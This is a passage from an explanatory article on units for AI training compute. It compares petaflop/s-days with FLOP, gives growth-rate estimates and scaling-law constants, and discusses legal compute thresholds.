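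The likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing against itself. Counting operations as for DQN makes it possible to separate the training from the play. DeepMind's 2017 paper describes a network of 40 blocks, each with two layers of 256 filters that cover 3 by 3 patches of a 19 by 19 board. A forward pass takes about 1.7×10^10 multiply-adds. DeepMind updated the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, so the updates alone took

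1.7×10^10 × 2 × 3 × 3.1×10^6 × 2,048 = 6.5×10^20 FLOP

which is Epoch AI's current figure. The system also played 29 million games against itself. If each lasted about 200 moves, and the network evaluated 1,600 positions before every move, the games took another 3×10^23 FLOP. That is within a factor of two of OpenAI's estimate. Epoch AI's figure almost certainly leaves out the games, while OpenAI's includes them.

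AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without the games it played against itself, so OpenAI's total is the better measure of the compute its training required. The lower figure is closer to a measure of how much the network learned from each position, and it is not comparable with totals that include the compute used to generate data.

If the lower figure is right, the largest run on OpenAI's chart would be Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6×10^21 FLOP in Epoch AI's table. Less than four years later, GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute, a doubling about every eight months. The growth of the largest runs therefore slowed after 2016 even if the AlphaGo systems are left out.

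### The current rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. This growth is equivalent to a doubling every 5.2 months and has made the five largest models about 10,000 times larger than their counterparts in 2020. Some of these sources give doubling times and others yearly growth, so the table converts each into the other.

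| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 models, 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 models, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI | ten largest, 2018–2024, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

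The difference between doubling every 3.4 months and every 5.2 months compounds over time. Grok 4 came out almost 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. If the largest run had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6×10^23 FLOP, it would have reached about 3×10^31 FLOP by then, some 50,000 times Grok 4's estimated total. Epoch AI's dashboard lists the largest known AI data center as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that data center would take about 550 years to complete a run of that size.

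AlphaGo Zero lay well above OpenAI's fitted line, so starting from it exaggerates the error. Lyzhov put the line at 100 times GPT-3's compute in early 2021. Extending it from there gives about 10^30 FLOP by July 2025, which is still 2,000 times too high. A slower rate did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and assumed fourfold annual growth, which gave 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, compared with its estimate of 2×10^25 for GPT-4. The growth rate was based partly on models released after GPT-3, so this was a check on the fit rather than a forecast.

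A newer model does not always use more training compute than the last. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less in its final training run than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total, including experiments, was probably higher. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Outside guesses for the biggest models of 2026 go up to about 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's total, while the 2018 trend would have multiplied compute by more than ten in a year.

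## Why later work counts plain FLOP

OpenAI's researchers went on using the petaflop/s-day after 2018, most influentially in their work on scaling laws, the equations that predict a model's performance from the resources spent on training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the law for compute as

L = (C_c / C)^0.050, with C_c = 3.1×10^8 petaflop/s-days

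Here L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and C is the training compute, assuming a model of the best size for that budget. C_c is the compute at which the predicted loss would fall to 1. It is more than 50 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A run of one petaflop/s-day should reach a loss of 2.66, and each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%.

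A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3. A table in the paper lists the training compute of 17 language models in both petaflop/s-days and "flops". The petaflop/s-day figures run from 1.9 to 3,640, a range that most people can read without exponents. Readers could easily see that a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters and RoBERTa-Large, an older model with 355 million, had each taken about 50 petaflop/s-days.

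The unit also suited BigScience, an open research collaboration that had received a block of time on a French supercomputer to train BLOOM, a multilingual language model. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, had 384 A100 chips for 18 weeks and expected 0.1 petaflop/s of useful work from each:

384 chips × 0.1 petaflop/s × 126 days = 4,838 petaflop/s-days

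They rounded this down to 4,500 to allow for downtime, which still left them 23% more than GPT-3 had used.

Most who still use the unit took it from Kaplan and colleagues. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, cite them for it, although one pass through their data took only 0.0173 petaflop/s-days, which an H100 at full speed would finish in about 25 minutes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) quotes the 2020 formulas with compute in PF-days. The investment firm Bond defined the unit in a note to a 2025 chart, although the Epoch AI data it cited was in FLOP.

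The newest example, *Piccolo* (November 2026), a paper on decision-making models, converts 6,300 hours on Alibaba's AI chips into about 32 petaflop/s-days. That total covers 647 training attempts and assumes that every chip ran at peak speed throughout, so it measures the chips' maximum capacity rather than the work they did. At 30–50% utilization, they would have performed 10 to 16 petaflop/s-days of work. The total is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 2018 figures.

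### The change of unit

Two influential papers of 2022 used FLOP throughout. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed "FLOPs budget" between a larger model and more training text. In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, to find the size with the lowest loss. They called the graphs IsoFLOP curves. In petaflop/s-days, the budgets would range from 0.07 to 35.

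The other paper was the study of compute trends by Sevilla and colleagues, whose group became Epoch AI. They kept OpenAI's two methods of estimating compute but labeled the vertical axis of their charts in FLOP.

Sevilla and colleagues comment on the petaflop/s-day only in their guide to estimating compute, where they call it a popular option that makes more sense for models from about 2016 onward. Their data began in 1952. The earliest systems used about 3×10^4 FLOP, or 3.5×10^-16 petaflop/s-days, and by the end of 2009 the trend had reached only 2×10^14 FLOP, or about two millionths of a petaflop/s-day. The unit is larger than every entry from the first six decades, which makes it an odd choice for this dataset. It would still have worked, because a logarithmic chart has the same shape in either unit.

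Writers probably have other reasons for counting plain FLOP, though these are inferred. "FLOP" is harder to mistake for a rate than "petaflops", as long as writers keep to the singular. It is also the unit that the rule of six gives, whereas an answer in petaflop/s-days would require replacing the six with 6.9×10^-20. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes the rule as a widely used convention and extends it to reinforcement learning. For each parameter and token, it counts 2 FLOP for generating the token, 2 for running it through a reference model and 6 for learning from it, a total of 10 that would be harder to check in petaflop/s-days.

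Petaflop/s-days are the natural result of multiplying chips by days, and FLOP of counting operations, the method that Epoch AI prefers.

A common unit also makes mistakes easier to see. Le Scao and colleagues list the budgets of seven large models, including 4,313 petaflop/s-days for DeepMind's Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher at 5.76×10^23 FLOP. The disagreement is obvious only after converting the second figure, which gives 6,670 petaflop/s-days. Le Scao and colleagues say they used the rule of six, but applying it to their own parameter and token counts gives 5,830. The rule closely reproduces their other six figures, so the Gopher entry is almost certainly a mistake.

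Others have tried to keep the numbers readable by adding a prefix to FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* divided Epoch AI's figures by 10^15 to get petaFLOP, a unit 86,400 times smaller than a petaflop/s-day, and called the result more "human-readable". Training GPT-3 took 314 million petaFLOP, which is not much easier to read than 3.14×10^23 FLOP. An archived version from April 2026, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain*, still described petaFLOP as commonly used. By December, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gave its unit as plain FLOP.

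Larger prefixes keep the numbers manageable for a while. *AI Sovereignty* treats the petaFLOP as more useful in the past and recommends exaFLOP (10^18) and zettaFLOP (10^21). *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), which describes models trained on images of human brain tissue, reports 94,200 exaFLOP, or 1,090 petaflop/s-days. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, however, so it outgrows each prefix in a little over four years.

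### Thresholds in law

Researchers had already switched to plain FLOP when lawmakers began to regulate AI by training compute, but the laws have made the switch hard to reverse. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California adopted the same number in its law on frontier models.

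These thresholds are round numbers in FLOP (10^25 and 10^26), but in petaflop/s-days they are about 116,000 and 1.16 million. A legislature that preferred a round number of petaflop/s-days might have chosen 100,000, which is 8.64×10^24 FLOP by the exact definition and 10^25 by OpenAI's rounded one. Whether a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP exceeded the limit would then have depended on which definition a court accepted.

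Developers now report compute in FLOP, the unit used in the law. *EngGPT2* (2026) measures chip speed in teraflop/s and chip use in hours, which convert easily to petaflop/s-days. It instead adds up the FLOP from every phase of training, for a total of 5.7×10^22 (about 660 petaflop/s-days). Since this is less than 1% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the paper concludes that the rules on systemic risk do not apply.

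### What the change does to formulas

Converting petaflop/s-days to FLOP multiplies every compute figure by the same number, 8.64×10^19. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance, so growth rates and doubling times stay the same. The exponents of scaling laws don't change either. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing models, the compute figures include a factor of five because the researchers averaged five models. The paper notes that leaving this factor out would shift the intercept of the fitted line but not the exponent.

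Hoffmann and colleagues could dispute Kaplan and colleagues' main practical advice without converting units, because the advice was about ratios. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most 1/10,000 of its compute, a comparison that also doesn't require a unit.

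Converting a scaling law from petaflop/s-days to FLOP changes its constants. The table shows Kaplan and colleagues' law and the similar one fitted for GPT-3, L = 2.57 × C^-0.048, in both units.

| Quantity | C in petaflop/s-days | C in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' exponent | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Kaplan and colleagues' constant C_c | 3.1×10^8 | 2.7×10^28 |
| GPT-3 exponent | 0.048 | 0.048 |
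| GPT-3 coefficient | 2.57 | 23.3 |
| Predicted loss at GPT-3's compute | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Anyone who enters compute in FLOP but leaves C_c at 3.1×10^8, its value in petaflop/s-days, will get about a tenth of the correct loss, or 0.27 instead of 2.66 for a run of one petaflop/s-day. Rounding the unit to 10^20 operations changes the predicted loss by only 0.7%, because 1.16 raised to the power of 0.050 is 1.007.

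The older unit has one advantage here, which is that its constants are easier to interpret. The 2.57 in the GPT-3 formula is the predicted loss of a model trained with one petaflop/s-day, a realistic amount of compute. The 23.3 would be the loss after a single operation, which is meaningless because a model that guessed at random among the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a lower loss, 10.8. But even the older unit's constants apply only to particular data. Kaplan and colleagues warn that theirs depend on how they divided text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

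### What neither unit records

A total in either unit leaves out the precision of the arithmetic. Some of the operations in Epoch AI's data aren't even floating-point, because it counts integer operations as FLOP for older models that used integer arithmetic.

A total also doesn't specify which operations it includes. Le Scao and colleagues distinguish "model FLOP", which the rule of six gives, from "hardware FLOP", which also include repeated calculations. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory, then compute them again when the backward pass needs them. BigScience expected each chip to perform about 150 teraflop/s counting hardware FLOP, but only 100 counting model FLOP. Its total of 4,838 petaflop/s-days in model FLOP would therefore have been about 7,260 in hardware FLOP.

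Neither unit accounts for the time that chips spend waiting for data, either. Memory has not sped up as fast as processors, so its bandwidth (the rate at which it delivers data) often limits a training run. Two recent projects on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips show how much the useful work per hour can vary. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74×10^24 FLOP in about six million chip-hours for a Swiss language model, an average of some 310 teraflop/s per chip. The brain-tissue models in *Samples, Sources, Space* averaged only 83 teraflop/s, so each operation took almost four times as much chip time. (The Apertus hours omit some overhead, so the real gap was slightly smaller.) *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) lists operations and hours separately because they measure different aspects of cost.

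The price of an operation also falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about a third less every year, so a fixed legal threshold covers more developers over time. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

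The most important omission may be how well developers use the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Extra compute can also bring no benefit. In Sagawa and Kojima's experiment, a chemistry model's loss kept falling through four passes over the data, but its ability to predict molecular properties peaked before the end of the first pass.

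Some hardware researchers want to replace the single FLOP count with a profile of each type of chip, covering its design, its manufacturing and how fully its owners use it. They argue that a FLOP no longer means the same thing on different machines, because some new chips perform larger steps than the multiply-add or have a particular network design built into their circuits. Developers who used such chips might build very capable systems while staying below a legal compute threshold.

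This argument is stronger for computing capacity than for training compute. Estimating how much useful work a data center can do requires knowing how its chips behave. But the rule of six depends only on the model and its training text, so it gives the same total whatever chips a developer uses. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly argues that the relation between compute and loss, which it calls a "ratio law", survives changes in hardware and software because it leaves out their details. Outsiders can also estimate a simple count from a few published numbers, while a detailed profile would require information that companies rarely release. It is sensible to keep the count for comparing training runs and to report precision, chip-hours and cost beside it.

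The H100-equivalent now expresses enormous computing capacities in terms of a familiar machine, much as the petaflop/s-day once did for training compute. Unlike the petaflop/s-day, it measures a rate of computation. Colossus 2, the data center at the top of Epoch AI's list, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. It could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 hours at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or two days at 40% utilization.
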